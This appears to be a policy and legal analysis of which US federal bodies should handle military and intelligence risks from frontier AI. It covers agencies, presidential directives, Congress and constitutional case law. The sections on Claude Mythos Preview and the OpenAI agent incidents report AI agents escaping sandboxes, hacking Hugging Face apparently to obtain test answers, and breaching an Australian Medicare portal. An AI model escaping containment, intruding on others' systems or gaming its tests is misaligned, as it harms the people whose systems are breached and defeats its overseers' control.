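# Which Federal Bodies Should Handle Military and Intelligence Risks from Frontier AI

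## The federal bodies involved and the kinds of rules they make

In the United States, five cabinet departments, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices share most of the work on the national security risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with no single federal body in charge. Many committees of Congress oversee them. Most of the rules come from presidential orders, which a President can change without a vote in Congress, so responsibilities have shifted more than once since 2023. Lawmakers, officials and companies disagree about which body should handle each task and which tasks Congress should write into law.

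The dispute is about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. President Biden adopted much the same definition in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, and tied it to results on widely accepted public tests. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. A "covered frontier model," a narrower category dating from 2026, is one that the director of the National Security Agency designates because its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

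Officials came to treat frontier models as a security matter partly because the models came mostly from private companies, which held much of the necessary computing power and expertise. By contrast, American security agencies had themselves pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. In NSM-25, Biden asked for tests of whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The White House also thought foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI technology for their own security purposes. The sponsors of a Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024) cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

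In June 2026, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had underscored both the risks and the opportunities of frontier AI in areas such as cyber. The opportunities complicate the choice of a responsible body, because several of the agencies that guard against the risks of these models also want to use them.

### The agencies and what each can do

Two presidential documents from June 2026 set many of the current assignments. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cyber risks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals with how military and intelligence agencies use AI.

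The Defense Department (the Pentagon) runs the armed forces. It has command authority, a very large budget and leverage as a major customer. Its Chief Digital and AI Office, created in 2022, develops data and AI tools and spreads them across the department.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects classified systems. Its director is also the "National Manager" for national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. The director can issue cybersecurity guidance for AI on these systems. The agency's AI Security Center works with companies to protect their models from theft and attack.

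The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community, a group of 18 organizations, and is the President's principal intelligence adviser. The director oversees the National Intelligence Program, which gives the office a say over budgets as well as priorities. In October 2026 President Trump also put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of an AI task force named the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal role, according to the Financial Express profile *Who is Jay Clayton?*, which puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027.

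The Commerce Department has two relevant units. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models under agreements with their developers. It has technical staff and a working relationship with the companies, but no power to compel them. It also has no statute of its own, though the Federation of American Scientists noted in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that members of both chambers had introduced bipartisan bills to provide one. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, the licensing rules for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. These rules can bind a company without its agreement. Commerce used them in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models for part of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

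The Department of Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and local utilities. CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies, but it relies mainly on advice and services when working with private operators.

The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration and runs national laboratories with large computers and staff cleared for weapons secrets. In NSM-25, Biden gave it the lead on nuclear risk. Few other bodies could do that work because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts access to the information a serious test would need.

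Treasury, a less obvious participant, has traditionally dealt with security by imposing financial sanctions and chairing the committee that reviews foreign investment. Its role in AI grew in 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead on the administration's response to Mythos, as Lau and colleagues report. Trump then put the department in charge of forming a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

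Several White House offices try to align the departments' work. The national security adviser and the National Security Council staff coordinate defense, intelligence and foreign policy. The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and technology. These offices have direct access to the President and can settle disputes between departments, but they run no laboratories and depend on the departments to carry out decisions. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews agency spending and writes AI rules for civilian agencies.

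### Kinds of rule and how each ends

These bodies act under rules of five main kinds.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Another statute, or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional | The yearly defense authorization act |
| Executive order | The President | A later order, a court ruling or, in many cases, a statute | Executive Order 14409 |
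| National security memorandum | The President | A later presidential directive or, in some cases, a statute | NSPM-11 |
| Agency directive | A department or agency head | A revision by the agency, often at the President's request | Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons |
| Contract term | An agency and a supplier | Amendment, expiry or termination | A clause that bars a supplier from disabling a military system |

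Statutes last longer than the other kinds of rules. A President cannot repeal or amend one alone, according to *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of work by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. This also makes a statute slow to correct once changes in the technology have made it outdated.

An executive order has legal force only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated by statute, according to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021). Congress can cancel or rewrite an order based on delegated power. If the order is based on Article II, as many military orders are, Congress may be unable to repeal it by legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019).

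A later President generally faces no such obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one rule through four administrations. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the rule in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. An order can also fail while still in force. Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay detention facility to be closed within a year of his taking office, but it was still open in 2024.

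The Defense Department's name shows the difference between an executive order and a statute. Trump made "Department of War" a secondary title by executive order in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but changing the legal name takes an act of Congress. The House included that change in its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

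National security memoranda differ from executive orders more in how public they are than in legal force. Richards finds no clear substantive distinction between the forms of presidential directive. Orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff do not have to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and many national security directives stay secret for years or decades. Trump published NSPM-11 but called for a classified annex within 90 days, and NSM-25 also had one, so outsiders can read only part of the policy.

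NSM-25, Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 end with nearly the same provisions, which make the work depend on available appropriations and give nobody a right to enforce the document in court. If an agency misses a deadline, the President can press it and Congress can ask why, but a company or citizen cannot sue under the document itself.

Agency directives are even easier to change. A department head can usually rewrite one unless a statute fixes its content, and the President can order a rewrite. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the policy every year. Formal regulations, which can bind the public, usually take longer because the agency must first publish a draft and consider comments.

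Contract terms bind only the parties that sign them, and federal agencies can normally end a contract "for convenience", meaning even when the supplier is not at fault. But if every large government buyer insists on the same clause, it can work much like a regulation for companies that want the business, and it needs no vote or public comment period.

### How Congress acts on security

Congress handles defense and intelligence largely through annual bills. An authorization act sets policy for an agency and permits its programs, and an appropriations act provides the money. The best-known authorization act is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and a companion act covers the intelligence agencies. Because Congress nearly always passes the NDAA, members try to attach other measures to it. In November 2026, lawmakers of both parties were working to add limits on AI chip exports to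 the fiscal year 2027 NDAA (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

That bill also shows how slow the route can be. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on July 22, 2026, including a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. MeriTalk reports that Senate Democrats had blocked debate on July 14, objecting to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. Both chambers must agree on one text before it goes to the President, and negotiations were still under way at last report.

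Congress's spending power is often the more direct control. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the department's military functions in fiscal year 2027, with nuclear weapons programs in a separate bill. Congress can refuse to fund a presidential directive, attach conditions to the money, or leave a new task without funds of its own. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 money for the clearinghouse that Trump told it to form.

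A milder tool is the required report, in which Congress orders an agency to explain in writing, by a set date, what it has done. Some reporting requirements carry penalties. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate's draft would restrict the travel of some defense officials until they met prescribed objectives.

Hearings put officials and executives on the public record. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* is a transcript of one such hearing, where members examined how AI models that find software flaws could affect critical infrastructure. If a witness or company will not cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. The majority party generally controls that power, so it passes to the other party when control of the chamber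 changes. On election night in 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, joked about how many subpoenas "we'll be printing".

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President's consent, but it needs that consent to enact new laws unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The Democrats' new majorities fall well short of two-thirds.

### Main events, 2023–2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, a government-wide order on safe and secure AI that also calls for a separate memorandum on national security.
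- October 24, 2024: Biden issues that memorandum, NSM-25, and divides the testing of frontier models among Commerce, the NSA and Energy.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) and orders a review of Biden's national security memoranda, but NSM-25 stays in force for another 16 months.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its National Policy Framework for AI, which CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* as a set of proposals for Congress to enact; one of them, which ANSI, the American standards institute, quotes in *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), is that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI.
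- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to covered frontier models voluntarily.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25 and, in the reading of Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), puts speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, and will take control in January 2027.

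## Four kinds of national security risk and the bodies suited to each

People who call advanced AI a national security risk may mean any of four things. Government use is the risk that the armed forces or intelligence agencies cause harm with their own AI systems, for example by striking the wrong target. Misuse is the risk that an outsider uses a private company's model to launch a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Theft and sabotage is the risk that a foreign state copies a model or secretly tampers with it. Loss of control is the risk that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little human oversight, does something harmful that its developer did not intend and no outsider told it to do.

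These risks call for different specialists and different legal powers, and no agency has all of them.

| Risk | Expertise needed | What must stay secret | Bodies best placed now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | Military operations, intelligence methods | Operations, targets, sources | Defense Department, intelligence agencies | Checks by people outside those agencies |
| Misuse | Hacking, biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons | Weapons knowledge, test results that would help an attacker | CAISI, NSA, Energy Department | Power to compel testing |
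| Theft and sabotage | Counterintelligence, computer security | What the government knows about foreign hackers | FBI, NSA, Commerce Department | Power to set security standards for private laboratories |
| Loss of control | Model behavior in training and testing | Unrepaired software flaws, company secrets | CAISI for expertise, FBI and CISA for the response | Duty to report, power to inspect or halt |

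The President and military commanders already have the legal power to deal with government use of AI, since they can order a system out of service. Independent scrutiny is harder to arrange. In November 2026 the Defense Department renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said its mission was to enable an "SI-First" military, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. An office with that mission is poorly placed to judge the tools it promotes. But an outside investigator would need a security clearance and access to operational records to establish, for example, what part AI played in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

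Assessing misuse risks takes several kinds of expertise. The NSA knows how to break into computers and the Energy Department knows how nuclear weapons work, while much of the relevant biology and chemistry is civilian science. Current rules emphasize cyber risks, so a model that could help a user make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it if the developer agreed. Export controls are compulsory, and the government used them to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model, but Congress designed them for technology that reaches foreigners.

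Work against theft and sabotage is closer to ordinary counterintelligence. The FBI investigates foreign spies, the NSA's AI Security Center advises developers, and Commerce can restrict exports. In October 2026 the Justice Department created a task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It coordinates cases against foreign states, criminal organizations and others who misuse AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche also wants it to help keep critical AI technologies away from bad actors, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports. But prosecutors usually get involved after a theft, when the copied model may already be abroad. No federal agency appears to have a general power to set minimum security standards for a private AI laboratory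 before a theft happens.

Loss of control is the risk the government has the least information about. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own logs, and the developer may not know that anything has happened. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents involving them. The memo also says that state laws in California, Illinois and New York are unlikely to help much, because the incident it studied probably fell below their reporting thresholds.

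Criminal law also fits poorly. Under the main federal computer-crime statute, prosecutors generally have to show that a person knowingly or intentionally entered a computer without permission. That is easier to prove against a hacker than against a company whose software escaped its control. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

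### Claude Mythos Preview

Real cases usually involve more than one kind of risk. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing its hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

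Anthropic's restriction dealt with misuse, but the other three risks were also relevant. A model too dangerous to sell freely is also worth stealing, and the restriction would protect little if a foreign state obtained a copy. Anthropic was working with parts of the government on Mythos, which made government use an issue too. In one episode, Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Covino and colleagues distinguish this from the later OpenAI incidents because a simulated user had told the model to escape and it did not go on to attack anyone.

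It was unclear who in Washington should respond. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an executive order on cyber defense and pre-release testing of capable models. Bessent reportedly feared that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. Trump pulled the draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, without warning either official. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly argued that developers were already cooperating and that the order might cause the United States to lose its narrow lead over China. Frazier's article treats the order as shelved, but Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same subject on June 2, the day the article came out.

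### The OpenAI agent incidents

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into other organizations' computer systems. The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The agents began to break out around July 9 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, apparently to find the test answers.

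Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, according to Covino and colleagues. The two companies first spoke around July 20. The FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed the hack, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries Reuters' reporting. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. By July 23, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing.

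There had been earlier signs. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on May 26 and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, yet the tests continued. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later traced probing of Hugging Face back to May 13. Casar had also asked whether OpenAI had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, and OpenAI's August 31 reply named none.

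The Australian breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light later. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The agent reached internal files and unpublished data but, as far as investigators could tell, no patient records.

OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and staff noticed the message a day later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according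 to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Federal agencies had only partial authority over these events. The FBI could investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face, and CISA could warn other companies about the software flaws. But the FBI, CISA and CAISI all lacked clear power to make OpenAI stop its tests, and no federal rule required the company to report either incident to an American agency.

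Executive Order 14409 was already in force in July, but it helped little. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the order's voluntary framework covers models used internally as well as those planned for release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the incident showed the need for testing that involves government agencies throughout. Warner had already proposed that the NSA test powerful models before release, but a requirement triggered only by release would have missed that prototype.

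Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). An Australian task force is examining whether anyone committed an offense in the Medicare breach. Enforcement could deter carelessness, but it depends on the authorities learning of breaches. In Australia, the company told them almost three months late.

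### Why overlap calls for a coordinator

For several days in July, Hugging Face could not be sure what kind of attack it had suffered. It could have come from a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a laboratory's own runaway test. A Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign made public in November 2025 was a case of misuse, because people directed Anthropic's Claude while it carried out most of the operations. The two attacks might look much alike to a victim. A plan that assigns each risk to a different agency can therefore fail in the first hours, before anyone knows which risk is involved.

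Precautions against one risk can also hinder work on another. Hugging Face reported that misuse safeguards on leading commercial models hindered its defense against an attack, so it used open-source models to reconstruct the attack. An agency concerned only with misuse would want those safeguards kept tight, while one that defends networks would want exceptions for trusted users, so someone has to settle the disagreement.

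That is a job for a coordinator rather than a lead agency. A lead agency carries out a task with its own staff, money and legal powers, and answers for the result. The Energy Department had this role for nuclear risk under NSM-25. A coordinator decides who leads, makes sure information reaches the right people and resolves disputes, but leaves the work to the departments. A single lead agency for all four risks would have to take on work it does not understand. The NSA, for instance, would have to judge biology experiments. A coordinator avoids this problem, but it has little effect if it cannot make a department act.

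Congress has a similar difficulty. After the Hugging Face incident, Casar wrote to OpenAI, members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the company for a briefing, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through a subcommittee on disaster management, as CyberScoop reported.

### The National Cyber Director

On paper, the United States already has a coordinator for cyber risks. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama each had a White House cybersecurity coordinator, but the first Trump administration eliminated the post in 2018. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an expert panel, recommended replacing it with a post established by law, and Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021.

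Frazier argues that the office lacks the authority and resources to handle AI. It has 85 full-time employees, and Trump proposed cutting its budget by $3 million just as it took on a new national cyber strategy. Cairncross, the director since August 2025, acknowledged having no technical background in the field. When the office was new, John Costello and Mark Montgomery, whom Frazier cites, pointed out that Congress had given the director many duties but few powers beyond those the President already had. A director's influence therefore depends on the President's confidence, and policy moved to the Treasury after Mythos, when Bessent had more of that confidence than Cairncross.

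Frazier wants the President to fund more technical staff and Congress to rewrite the cyber director's statute. The model is the US Trade Representative. The State Department led trade talks until 1962, when Congress created a separate negotiator in the President's office, and by the end of the 1970s the law gave that official "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier proposes similar wording for the cyber director, who would also gain the power to reconcile agencies' regulations and more authority over cyber spending across the government.

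Frazier's diagnosis is stronger than the proposed remedy. Some of the evidence about Cairncross comes from unnamed sources describing one episode, and Chris Inglis, the first person to hold the job, endorsed the nomination. The comparison with trade is also imperfect, because the Trade Representative conducts negotiations and so is a lead agency as well as a coordinator. Of Frazier's proposals, control over spending would probably matter most, since departments could not ignore it as easily as a title. Even then, the office would cover only some of the risks, because a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help or a targeting error by the armed forces is not mainly a cyber problem.

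### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's own, broader answer to the coordination problem is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton. Trump announced it in a social media post on October 4, 2026, five days after six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent is also a member. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, which shared in testing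 models under NSM-25.

The task force has a thin legal basis. It adopted a charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), but Congress has not authorized it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized it for lacking that authorization. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many documents, but it does not specify what each agency may do to a private developer. The task force is supposed to look for improvements that the government can make under existing authorities, according to *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026). It therefore has to rely on the powers of its members' own agencies.

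The task force's assigned work covers some of the gaps. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the President's science advisers will write a study for it on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The list covers misuse and loss of control fairly well but omits government use and model theft. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. Stan counts the task force's 120 days from the charter's adoption, which would move its deadline to February 12, 2027.

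Michael has the job most closely related to the summer's incidents, which is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notice, but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting and has not decided whether reporting should be legally required. Michael may also be a poor choice for the job, because a company might hesitate to describe its failures to a department that buys its models.

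For now the administration relies on the accord, which Trump called morally binding but which creates no legal requirements. Its signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3, task force members met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. None of the milestones in that account commits a company to tell the government when an agent escapes.

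## What the Constitution assigns to Congress and to the President

A President would need authority from the Constitution or a statute to force AI companies to keep the promises in the White House accord. Congress also needs constitutional authority to bind the armed forces. The Constitution divides power over national security between the two branches, and they have argued about parts of the boundary since the 1790s.

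| Subject | Congress (Article I) | President (Article II) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Raises the army, maintains the navy and makes rules for both | Commands them |
| War | Declares war and makes rules on captures | May repel an attack without waiting for Congress, as courts read the text |
| Money | Levies taxes and decides what the Treasury may spend | Signs or vetoes spending bills |
| Private business | Regulates commerce among the states and with foreign countries | Carries out the statutes |
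| Diplomacy | The Senate approves treaties and ambassadors | Negotiates treaties and receives foreign ambassadors |

A federal law on how companies build or release AI models would rest mainly on Congress's power to regulate commerce. A law on how soldiers use AI would rest on its power to make rules for the armed forces, which already supports the military's criminal code. Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every President must ask it for new army funding at least that often.

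The President's military power rests largely on a short clause naming the President "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy." Prakash's *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* describes the title as common and fairly modest in the eighteenth century. Britain had hundreds of commanders in chief, nearly all subordinate to another, and the Continental Congress gave orders to George Washington while he held the title. Prakash compares the role to an editor in chief. On this reading, Presidents owe much of their influence over the military to other powers, such as appointing and removing officers and vetoing bills.

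Recent administrations of both parties have taken a broader view of presidential power. Lawyers in the Clinton administration argued that the President alone may choose who exercises tactical control over American troops. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations objected to Congress's limits on moving prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay.

### Youngstown and its three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion.

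A President's powers rise and fall with what Congress has done, wrote Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. The opinion describes three situations:

1. The President acts with Congress's approval, express or implied. Presidential authority is then at its maximum, because it combines the President's own powers with everything that Congress can delegate. A challenger usually has to show that the whole federal government lacks the power.
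2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President can rely only on powers that come with the office, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which both branches may have authority. Events tend to decide such cases more than legal theory does, and long inaction by Congress can invite a President to act.
3. The President acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress has no power to control the subject.

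The government conceded that no statute authorized the steel seizure. Congress had passed laws on when the government could take private property, and Truman had followed none of them. Jackson therefore ruled out both congressional authorization and congressional silence, which left the category where presidential power is at its lowest ebb. The government argued that American troops in Korea needed the steel, but Jackson refused to let a President gain control over domestic industry by sending troops abroad.

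Jackson would have given a President much more freedom over the armed forces themselves, with "the widest latitude" to command them against the outside world. But he recognized that Congress's power to make rules for the forces might "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions." A President therefore starts with a much stronger constitutional basis for giving orders to a missile crew than to a software company.

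Deciding what Congress wanted is often the difficult step. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed American hostages. No statute specifically allowed this, but the justices took related laws and a long history of similar settlements as signs that Congress accepted it. In the 1952 steel seizure case, the Court had instead treated related laws as evidence against President Truman's claim of authority.

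### Cases on war and foreign affairs

Presidents have won their clearest court victories in defense and diplomacy. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, ordered before Congress authorized it, reasoning that a President must meet force with force. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), it described the President's foreign affairs powers in sweeping terms, although Congress had authorized the arms embargo at issue. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a President won while acting against the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest. Congress had passed a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem, and the Court held that only the President may recognize foreign governments and their territory.

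Other cases show that statutes can bind a President in wartime. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration also told captains to stop ships sailing from those ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court held a captain who had followed those instructions liable for damages. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court rejected George W. Bush's military tribunals because they violated the military code Congress had enacted.

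*Zivotofsky* concerned diplomacy, and no court appears to have struck down a statute for invading the President's power to conduct military operations. In *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a memorandum for Congress, Mulligan (2017) found no such case. Judges often avoid these disputes by ruling that the plaintiff has no right to sue or that the question is political. This helps Presidents in practice, because they can act first and Congress then has to stop them.

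### Delegation and the reach of old statutes

Congress can delegate much of this work to an agency. A delegation is valid if the statute contains an "intelligible principle," meaning a goal and some limits on the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for failing this test in only two cases, both in 1935. It confirmed this lenient approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a program in which a regulator sets the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service. Congress could therefore probably let an agency decide which AI models are dangerous enough to need testing, as long as the law described the danger and what the agency could do about it.

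An agency that relies on a statute written before modern AI faces more legal difficulty. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear permission from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from forcing a national shift away from coal, and in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling about $430 billion in student debt.

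*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) added a second obstacle. For 40 years, under a case called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress has plainly left a decision to the agency's discretion, judges check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. A restriction on a model would thus be much easier to defend under a statute covering models the Commerce Secretary "determines" to be dangerous than under a new reading of an old word such as "export."

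Biden's 2023 AI order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on supplying the country's defense, to require developers to report on their most powerful models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that this stretched the law beyond its text and history. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for AI models.

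The most important recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which concerns the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets a President who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad block or regulate many dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and the government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. They reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and noted that no earlier President had used the act to impose tariffs.

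The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. In the main dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, favored an exception for foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review's article finds the doctrine more tenuous after the case.

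It is therefore unsettled whether the doctrine would apply to a security order about AI. Roberts relied heavily on the fact that only Congress can impose tariffs in peacetime, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. The government had also conceded that the President had no tariff power of his own. It would be less likely to concede that he had no power of his own over a model it considered a threat to the country. Still, a lawyer defending such an order would face six justices who recently declined to read a vague verb as granting a very large power.

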